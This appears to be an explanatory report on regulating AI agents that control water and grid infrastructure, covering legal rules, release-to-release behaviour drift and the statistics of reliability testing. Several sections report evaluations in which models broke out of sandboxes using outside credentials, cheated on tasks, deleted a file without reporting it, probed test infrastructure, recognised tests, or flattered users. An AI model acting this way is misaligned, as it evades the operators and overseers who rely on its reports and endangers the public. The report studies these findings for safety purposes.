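| AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | AI that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline, where separate safety systems keep working |
| AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | AI that forecasts electricity demand, where other systems handle safety |
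| AI that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | AI that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check |

A person may well make the final decision in both entries in the last row. The European Commission also counts a tool that forecasts grid imbalances as not high-risk because the link between the tool and the harm is indirect, though it accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability.

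An agent that sets the chlorine dose by itself might be sold as a way to save chemicals. Under the Commission's draft reading, the agent is probably outside the rules because it optimises performance. Under the amended text, it seems to be inside them because a wrong dose can poison people. The utility might reply that its shut-off works independently, so a failure of the agent alone endangers nobody, and the gas pipeline example supports that reply. The Commission wrote the draft before the amendment became law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines won't be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rules mean.

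If the agent counts as high-risk, its provider must manage risks throughout the agent's life, document its design, build in logging and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. The provider assesses its own compliance. For infrastructure, the Act doesn't require an outside body to examine the system before it goes on sale, though authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines.

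### Montana's law

On 16 April 2025, Montana's governor signed one of the few US laws that mention AI in control of infrastructure. Its title still includes the phrase "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure" (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025), but the law contains no such requirement.

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires operators to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying such a system, and to consider NIST's framework for AI risks or a similar one when writing it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law. The law omits two requirements that were in an earlier draft, according to the text at Legiplex. Operators would have had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a plan for keeping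 the facility running without AI and review it each year.

Many agents may not be covered. The law concerns AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) does not define that term. The law excludes systems that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. Commercial language models generally come with such a policy, so an agent that gives advice is probably exempt.

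The rest of the act protects the right to own and use computers. Government restrictions on lawful computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and the act lists risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest. A state agency that wanted to approve AI agents before use might first have to show that a written policy is not enough.

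### Who has to approve an agent before it is used?

Most of these rules govern the operator and leave the choice of software to it. The table shows what would happen if an operator wanted to give an agent control of a set-point:

| Rules | Approval before use | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | An independent assessor, often from the same company, reviews the safety system; nobody has to approve the agent | Record demands on the safety system and assess changes to it |
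| NERC standards | The utility authorises its own change | Keep baselines, pass audits, pay fines for violations |
| US nuclear rules | The NRC must approve changes that fail the tests in 10 CFR 50.59 | Stay within the licence and keep licensed operators at the controls |
| US drinking-water rules | A state may have to approve a substantial change to the plant | Meet water-quality limits and employ licensed operators |
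| CISA guidance | None | None that bind |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider assesses its own system, if it is high-risk | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |
| Montana's law | None | Write a risk management policy |

Only the nuclear regulator clearly has the power to examine a particular control system and reject it before it operates. The EU requires an assessment in advance but lets the provider carry it out. Under the NERC standards, a grid operator can install a new release without outside approval, as long as it documents the change and keeps its security controls working.

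A US waterworks has the most freedom. If its state doesn't treat new software as a substantial change, the waterworks could let an agent set the chlorine dose without asking anyone, and the regulator might not know about the agent until a water sample fails a test.

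## Why does the assumption of fixed behaviour fail for AI agents?

A state regulator that wanted to approve a chlorine-dosing agent would first have to say exactly what it was approving. Aviation and car regulators can usually do this, because their approvals rest on four assumptions about software:

1. People can identify the approved item, down to the exact version.
2. Its behaviour follows from requirements that somebody has reviewed.
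3. The evidence about it stays valid until someone changes it.
4. When someone makes a small change, engineers can trace the effects.

The thrust-reverser software in the aviation example meets all four assumptions. Conventional software can also violate them, as when Boeing misjudged what its changes to MCAS would affect, but engineers treat such violations as mistakes that better work could have prevented.

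An AI agent violates them in ordinary use. Most agents rely on a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The utility's software sends it text, such as sensor readings and an operator's question, and gets text back. The behaviour of such an agent can change for six reasons:

| Source of change | Who causes it | Does the model's name change? | Example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
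| New weights | Supplier | Usually | The agent recommends a different dose for the same readings |
| Serving software, hardware and filters | Supplier | No | A different model answers some of the agent's requests |
| Random variation | Nobody | No | The same readings produce two different recommendations |
| Edited instructions and tools | Utility, agent vendor or supplier | No | A new line tells the agent to save chemicals |
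| Accumulated memory | The agent, during use | No | A note about a faulty analyser outlives the repair |
| Retirement of a version | Supplier or government | The old name stops working | The utility must switch to a version it hasn't tested |

### From one release to the next

Suppliers often release new model weights. The AI company Anthropic released version 5 of its most capable model in June 2026 and version 5.1 on 1 September. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

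An update can change how a model handles a familiar task. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the two models behind ChatGPT on seven kinds of task. When asked whether a number was prime or composite, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time in March and 51% in June, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-3.5, the older model, got much better at the same questions. GPT-4 got worse partly because the June version less often followed instructions to work through a problem step by step.

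Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the many readers who concluded GPT-4 had become less capable were confusing behaviour with capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which suppliers don't repeat for an existing model because it is so expensive. They do repeat fine-tuning, which affects whether the model displays a capability in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study also tested only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite" would seem to have lost an ability it may never have had.

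The objection is sound, and a utility may be able to restore the old performance by rewording the prompt. But a dosing agent's test records no longer apply if the next version responds differently to the same readings. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described how developers come to trust a certain behaviour, it changes without their knowledge, and the application they built on it starts to malfunction.

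### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of a bad update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. On 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

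OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but no engineer turns that requirement into code. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with a mixture of reward signals and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The requirement influences which signals OpenAI chooses, and training on those signals produces the model's behaviour.

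The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An engineer who changes the thrust-reverser delay can list everything that reads it, but nobody can list everything a new reward signal will affect, because training on it can adjust any weight in the network.

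The checks before release also failed to prevent the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later called this the wrong decision and concluded that no launch is "small".

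A sycophantic agent would be a hazard in a control room. Suppose an operator suspects the chlorine analyser is reading too low and proposes to ignore it. The utility may be counting on the agent to point out that a second analyser agrees with the first. If the agent praises the operator's judgement instead, the utility loses that check, and nothing in the agent's logs would look like a malfunction.

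### How far apart releases are in 2026

Current models differ greatly, including in behaviour that matters to a plant. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent's actions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it 39% of the time. Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so 3.1% of the time. The equivalent at a waterworks would be an agent that finds an engineer's password in a shared folder and uses it to log in to a controller outside its remit.

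The newer model is far safer by this measure, but its release makes the old evidence obsolete, just as a decline in safety would. After a utility had run Mythos 5 for months, its operators would know when to distrust the model, and its engineers would have set alarms to catch its typical mistakes. Mythos 5.2 may make fewer mistakes, but they may be ones that the operators don't expect and the alarms don't catch.

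Improvement on one measure is also weak evidence of improvement on others. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. The same release needed improvement in some areas of child safety, which Anthropic largely addressed by editing the system prompt, or standing instructions, of its own chat service. A company that builds an agent on the model writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get that fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release again describes results on standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

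Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect models that recognise tests. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. The share of audit transcripts with such signs rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a utility can't tell how much of an improvement in a test would carry over to a working plant. Repeating the same test on each release doesn't solve this, since a later release may be better at recognising it.

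The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, compares models from different suppliers by measuring how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Similarly, an agent told to cut pumping costs could run down the water reserve for firefighting.

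OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released within a week of each other in November, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The choice of model can therefore change the rate of a dangerous behaviour almost eightyfold. The tracker compares separate products, so it doesn't show what happens when a customer upgrades an agent.

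None of these tests involved a pump or a circuit breaker. The closest evidence for the grid comes from the Grid-Agent simulation, in which changing only the language model could more than halve the success rate. A live agent's success rate might fall by a similar amount if its model changed, even if everything the utility had built around the model stayed the same.

### Changes under an unchanged name

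A version number does not always identify the model that answers a request. Anthropic sells its top model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which share the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec explains that when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.2, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said such substitutions occurred in under 5% of sessions.

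A waterworks agent might trigger either filter, for example by asking how long a pathogen survives at a given chlorine level or why a controller has an unexpected network port open. The utility would then be acting on an answer from Opus, though it had tested Fable. The filters also change between releases. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so the share of requests each model answered had changed along with the weights.

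The cybersecurity filters also interfere with tasks that contain no security work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Because the two models have identical weights, the whole gap comes from the filters.

Behaviour can also change within a single version of a model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new filter on 1 July 2026, after US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Users complained that the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside test found that the weights were the same but the filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A certificate that listed the model's name and weights would still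 have appeared valid, because neither had changed.

Independent tests can have the same problem, because evaluators often work on an unfinished version. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, using a snapshot that a later METR report calls "Model 3 Early". An aviation regulator would expect the manufacturer to justify applying results from an early build to the finished one.

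### Faults in the serving system

Suppliers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that made its models' answers worse for several weeks while the weights stayed the same.

The first fault appeared on 5 August, when Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine adjustment to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share of misrouted requests rose to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

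An agent that requests a dose every five minutes makes 288 requests a day, so at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, an average of two or three would go to the wrong server. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests from the same user tended to go there too. Most waterworks might therefore have noticed nothing while a few received poor answers all day. The misrouted share also depended on where customers bought the model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

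Two further faults came from changes in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into program code. The other affected how the model chooses tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its answer. For each token, the model calculates how likely every possible continuation is and picks one of the more likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely token sometimes dropped out of the list, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and for some requests the method of finding the most likely tokens returned completely wrong results.

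This bug appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The FAA's guidance lists a new compiler among the things to check after a change, and Anthropic's experience supports including it. But a customer doesn't know when a supplier changes its compiler, so it doesn't know when to check.

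Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. An agent that sends a wrong dose to a pump may notice and correct the error within a minute, as an agent writing a program can, but by then some of the wrongly dosed water has entered the network.

### Different answers to the same question

Even with no fault and no update, a hosted model may answer the same question differently each time. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model picks at random among likely tokens. Developers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. The answers should then be identical, but in practice they often differ.

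In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why a model can give different answers to the same prompt. It sent an openly available model one request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different answers, according to Morph's summary of the work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

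The cause is how computers round numbers. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. In the passages quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines finds that results vary mainly because of changes in batch size. A server handles requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with the load and affects how the chips carry out the calculation. Engineers had commonly blamed processors that finish their parts of a calculation in varying order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

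The advice a waterworks receives can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but in a control room the two nearly equal candidates might be "raise" and "hold". If an answer appears eight times in 1,000, a test that runs each case once will miss it more than 99% of the time. Engineers can run the thrust-reverser tests once and rely on the result, but an agent's tests must be repeated many times because they measure rates.

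Thinking Machines also wrote software that makes the calculation independent of the batch, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. According to Morph, full determinism adds about 34% overhead. The server's operator has to install such software, so customers of a hosted model can't get this repeatability unless the supplier offers it.

Random variation also hides real changes. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations in August 2025, and users' first complaints looked like ordinary fluctuation. A utility watching one agent at one plant has much less data than Anthropic for detecting a decline.

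### Instructions, tools and memory

An agent includes a model, the instructions the model receives with every request, the tools it can use and the rules for what it stores between tasks. The utility or its agent vendor can change the instructions, tools or storage rules without changing the model.

Editing the instructions is the smallest change anyone can make to an agent, often a single sentence, and its effect depends on the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the basic instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But the anti-cheating instructions increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, as models searched the web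 less for solutions and probed the test's infrastructure more.

Before a utility changes models, its engineers may have spent months refining the instructions for the old one, adding a sentence after each near miss. Those sentences are safety measures, but the evidence that they work comes only from the old model. A sentence that prevented an unwanted behaviour in that model might have no effect on the new one, or might make the behaviour worse.

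Changes in tools are easier to overlook. Suppose the agent reads chlorine levels from a database, and the database's owner changes the query to return the hourly average instead of the latest reading. The number keeps the same name and unit. A conventional controller would have the same problem, but its engineers would have documented the connection in its design. An agent that chooses its own tools may start to rely on a source that nobody expected it to use.

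Many agents keep notes from earlier tasks and read them again later, so their memory changes without anyone editing it. An agent might record in March that analyser 2 reads high and that operators ignore it. If the utility replaces the analyser in April, the agent might still discount a genuine high reading in July because of its note. OpenAI saw a related effect when it reviewed the GPT-4o update, finding that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase.

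The FAA's distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI is a poor fit for an agent that keeps a memory between tasks. Its weights are frozen, as aviation requires, but its behaviour still changes with experience. Two waterworks that installed the same release on the same day could have agents that behave differently a year later. The utility can prevent this by erasing the memory after each task or by treating it as a controlled file that only staff may change, but then the agent doesn't learn from local experience.

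### What version pinning restores

Programmers have complained about unannounced changes to AI models for years. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

The usual remedy is version pinning, in which a customer commits to one identified version instead of whatever the supplier currently serves. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under one name, but a developer who had chosen a dated version through OpenAI's programming interface kept that version throughout. For a utility, pinning restores much of the first assumption, because staff can record which weights they tested. They can also decide, within limits, when to move to the next version.

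Pinning a model version fixes the weights, but the supplier can still change the rest of the service. Every model in Anthropic's account of the serving faults had a fixed version, so customers who had pinned one received the same bad answers as everyone else. Pinning wouldn't have prevented the new filter on Fable 5 either. A contract could require the supplier to announce changes to filters and serving software, but the supplier can't announce a fault it hasn't noticed.

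The supplier also decides how long a pinned version stays available. Running an old model ties up expensive chips, so suppliers retire versions as customers move to newer ones. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. By comparison, California's utilities commission took six and a half months to approve one of Waymo's filings. If a regulator took that long to approve each new version of a dosing agent, the supplier could retire the approved version before the regulator had approved its replacement.

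Operators may sometimes get no useful notice. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resulted from a government order, which no contract with the supplier could have prevented. A plant that depended on either model would have had to run without it until July or switch to a model it hadn't tested.

### Keeping the weights on site

A utility can go further by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. It can then keep the same weights, serving software, drivers and chips for as long as it likes. Its record of these components could come close to the index that aviation requires. A grid operator's 35-day check for unauthorised changes would also work, because replacing the model would change a file in the control centre.

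| What the utility gets | Latest hosted version | Pinned hosted version | Weights on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights every day | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same serving software and filters | No | No | Yes, until the utility patches them |
| The same output for the same input | No | Rarely | Possible, but slower |
| Control over the retirement date | No | No | Yes |
| Fixes and help from the supplier | Yes | Until retirement | Little or none |
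| Behaviour that follows from reviewed requirements | No | No | No |

A utility that wants a model it can keep unchanged has fewer to choose from, and some of these behave badly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's tests, says that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, though two closed models did worse. A utility may therefore have to choose between a well-behaved model that its supplier can alter and a worse-behaved one that it can keep unchanged.

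### What a frozen model still lacks

Freezing a model fixes its behaviour but doesn't explain it. After a year of unchanged operation, nobody can trace a weight to a requirement any better than on the first day. If a frozen agent confuses two similarly named valves, it will keep doing so at every site that uses it. Staff can learn about a stable flaw and guard against it, but only after encountering it, and a flaw triggered by a rare combination of readings may not appear for years.

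The agent's inputs don't stay fixed either. A river floods and changes the water's chemistry, the utility connects a new suburb, a technician installs a different make of analyser, and new operators phrase their questions in new ways. The old test results still describe the model correctly, but only under conditions that no longer hold at the plant. A utility can declare an operating domain, as in aviation, for things it can measure, such as temperature, flow and chlorine demand, but it can hardly do so for the contents of every document an agent might read.

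Attackers also keep learning. The export controls on Fable 5 followed the discovery of a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards. Poireault reports that the new filter blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. If someone finds a similar jailbreak for a model that a utility has frozen on its own servers, the utility has to build the filter itself or replace the model, and either step changes the frozen agent.

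New knowledge can weaken old evidence even when the model has not changed. Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "very low", but in September it raised this to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A utility with a frozen model would need someone to follow such findings and decide whether they undermine its safety case. Once the supplier has moved to newer models, there may be nobody outside the utility still studying that version.

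The computers that run the model also need maintenance. Operating systems and chip drivers receive security patches, and a utility that doesn't install them leaves a known weakness in equipment connected to its plant. But installing them may alter the model's arithmetic, as happened when Anthropic rewrote a few lines of its own software. In most cases the effect will be trivial or nil, but the utility can only find out by repeating some of the tests.

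A utility that keeps one version of a model must eventually replace it, either because the chips fail or because the model has become so much weaker than its successors that keeping it is hard to justify. After five years, the utility has to make one large change in place of perhaps twenty small ones. Its instructions, alarm settings and operators' habits are all adapted to a model that no longer resembles anything on sale.

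## How much can testing prove before the next release arrives?

A utility that takes a new model every three months has about 2,190 hours to learn how one release behaves before the next replaces it. Because nobody can trace a language model's behaviour to reviewed requirements, the safety argument depends heavily on how the agent performs when it runs. A clean record of a few months can prove little, as a short calculation shows.

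### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes dangerous mistakes at a constant average rate of r per hour, and each mistake is independent of the others. The chance that it makes none in T hours is:

e^(−rT)

When rT equals 3, this chance is about 5%. An agent with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting through T hours without a failure. Engineers who see a clean record of that length can rule out such rates with 95% confidence:

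95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / T

To show that an agent fails at most once in ten million hours, the strict end of SIL 2 for continuous use, engineers need 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 30 million failure-free hours. One plant would take about 3,400 years. Many plants running the same release can pool their hours:

| Sites | Hours in three months | Upper bound per hour | Failures at one site that the record rules out |
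|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,190 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | More often than once a month |
| 50 | 109,500 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | More often than once in 4 years |
| 1,000 | 2.19 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | More often than once in 83 years |

A thousand sites would need 3.4 years to collect 30 million hours of operation, and by then the supplier would have issued about fourteen releases. A quarter without a dangerous failure at those sites would only show that the rate is probably below one per site every 83 years, which could still mean up to twelve dangerous failures a year across all thousand sites. A single failure during the trial would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/T to about 4.7/T, where T is the total hours of operation.

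The same rule works for equipment that acts only when needed, with T as the number of demands. A shut-off that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, which engineers can run on a test bench in a few weeks.

### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation holds only if the software stays the same throughout the trial. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to arguing that robots and driverless cars are safe, makes this a condition of any reliability claim based on testing. If a supplier changes a filter or a compiler partway through, the testing after that change is strictly speaking a second trial.

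Trial conditions must also match those in later use. A release that lasts three months can't be tested in all four seasons, and a trial at a thousand sites during the same dry summer provides very little evidence about floods. The pooled bound is an average across sites, so it may not apply to a plant with unusual source water.

Failures must also be independent. An agent that misreads one analyser may keep misreading it for days, so its thousandth hour on that analyser adds less evidence than its first. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives bounds that don't require this assumption.

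Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. If staff detect only half of the overdoses, the true bound is 6/T.

### Older results on the limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 established that testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as the most critical systems need. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years for one system.

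Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and then extend the curve, but they have to extend it far beyond anything they have observed, and nothing guarantees that it keeps its shape. They can also run several separately written programs and have them vote. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours will fail together very rarely if their failures are independent. Checking for independence means waiting for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. A utility that has one language model check another faces the same difficulty, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

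Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record lets people expect. If an engineer starts with no view about the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely, the chance of a further t hours without failure, after T clean ones, is:

T / (T + t)

After a year without failures, the chance of a second such year is only one half. The engineer needs strong reasons beyond that record to expect much better.

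IEC 61508 has not fully resolved how much statistical testing can prove. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends such testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, gives the best-known estimate for cars. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles without a human driver, but that total is spread across many software releases.

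### How much of the old record a new release inherits

If testing has to start from zero with every release, a quarterly cycle leaves too little time to prove much. Most engineers would treat a year of good service by the old version as some evidence about the new one, but it is hard to say how much.

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. A full prior gives a probability for every possible rate, and nobody can justify such a prior for a system with few or no recorded failures. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below one in a million hours". The assessor then finds the prior that fits this belief and is least favourable to the safety claim. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites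 a proof that in a simple case this worst prior has only two possible failure rates, which makes the calculation easy.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to a system that gives way to a "thought-to-be-better" one. They combine the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement. A simplified case for the chlorine agent runs as follows:

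1. The old release ran for 2.19 million hours at a thousand sites without a dangerous failure. An assessor who began with no view can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Engineers who know this record are 90% confident that the new release is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts, 5% and 10%, never overlap. That leaves 85% confidence that the new release also meets the 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ limit, before it has run for a single hour.
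3. The utilities want 95% confidence in a weaker claim, that the new release stays below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for an ordinary controller. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 15% just above 10⁻⁵, where a bad release is hardest to detect.

After T clean hours with the new release, the confidence is then:

0.85 × e^(−0.0000014 T) ÷ [0.85 × e^(−0.0000014 T) + 0.15 × e^(−0.00001 T)]

It reaches 95% after about 140,000 hours. The saving depends heavily on the belief in step 2:

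| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Clean hours needed | Sites needed to collect them in three months |
|---|---|---|
| No old record used | 300,000 | 137 |
| 70% | 270,000 | 123 |
| 90% | 140,000 | 64 |
| 99% | 22,000 | 11 |

The old release's record adds almost nothing if we are only 70% confident that the new release is no worse, but it provides nearly all the evidence at 99% confidence. That confidence can't come from the failure-free hours themselves, because the old release accumulated them. It has to come from knowledge of what changed, from comparisons on the same tests, or from the supplier's history. If one of a supplier's last twenty releases was worse than its predecessor, about 95% is the most confidence anyone could defend. The confidence must also be about dangerous failures at a plant. A release that writes better code and scores higher in general may still be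 worse at detecting a faulty analyser. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Littlewood and colleagues warn against using beliefs about an old system as the prior for a new one. This gives optimistic answers even when everyone is certain that the new system is better. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the old release has a flaw that causes a failure every 1,000 hours, and a 90% chance that it has none. If they assume the same odds for the new release, 10,000 hours without a failure would practically rule the flaw out. But the new release might have reduced the flaw to one failure every 100,000 hours instead of removing it. Testing for 10,000 hours would probably not reveal the remaining flaw, and the engineers would underestimate the expected failure rate by a factor of about 180.

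*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines phrases that licensing bodies already use, such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent". A claim of this kind relies on evidence from a related system or setting and on a belief that the new case is no worse. Stating that belief as a number at least lets a regulator ask where the number came from.

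Old evidence also helps only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the example of a driverless car that moves to different operating conditions with its software unchanged. The assessors start 80% confident in the car and 90% confident that the new conditions are no harder. With 200 clean scenarios under the new conditions, their confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to 89.9%. Further old scenarios add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the new conditions are harder.

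### Building confidence a step at a time

Manufacturers never prove a new aircraft's lifetime reliability before its first commercial flight. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had completed over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand. The regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months and the few aircraft that will fly then. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in the next six, when more aircraft will be flying.

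*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this practice into a method for rolling out a new type of system while keeping the risk at each stage acceptable. The limit it puts on that risk depends on the assessor's initial confidence. If the utilities start out 90% sure that a release has no dangerous fault, and each stage runs for as many hours as all the earlier ones together, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next stage is 2.6%. If each stage runs for ten times as many hours as all the earlier ones together, it is 7.3%. With no initial confidence, the method gives no useful limit, because in the worst case a failure in the next stage is almost certain even at the slower pace.

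The slower pace fits badly with quarterly releases. A release that runs at one site for its first week and then doubles its total operating hours every week reaches a thousand sites in week 12, and the next release arrives in week 13.

The starting belief is also hard to defend for a language model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts simple protection software, which may well contain no faults, with the machine learning in driverless cars, which nobody can expect to be fault-free. As a partial solution, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests adding safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods and start from a stronger belief.

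### What the tests of grid agents measure

Operating hours are scarce, so researchers have begun to build standard tests for agents that do grid studies. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a search problem on a test network with 39 buses. The network has 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs of failures. The agent must report the 20 pairs that would overload the rest of the network most, but it may run the full calculation for only 80 pairs. A hidden program calculates all 1,035 and scores the report. Each reported pair earns full credit only if the agent's log records the full calculation for it.

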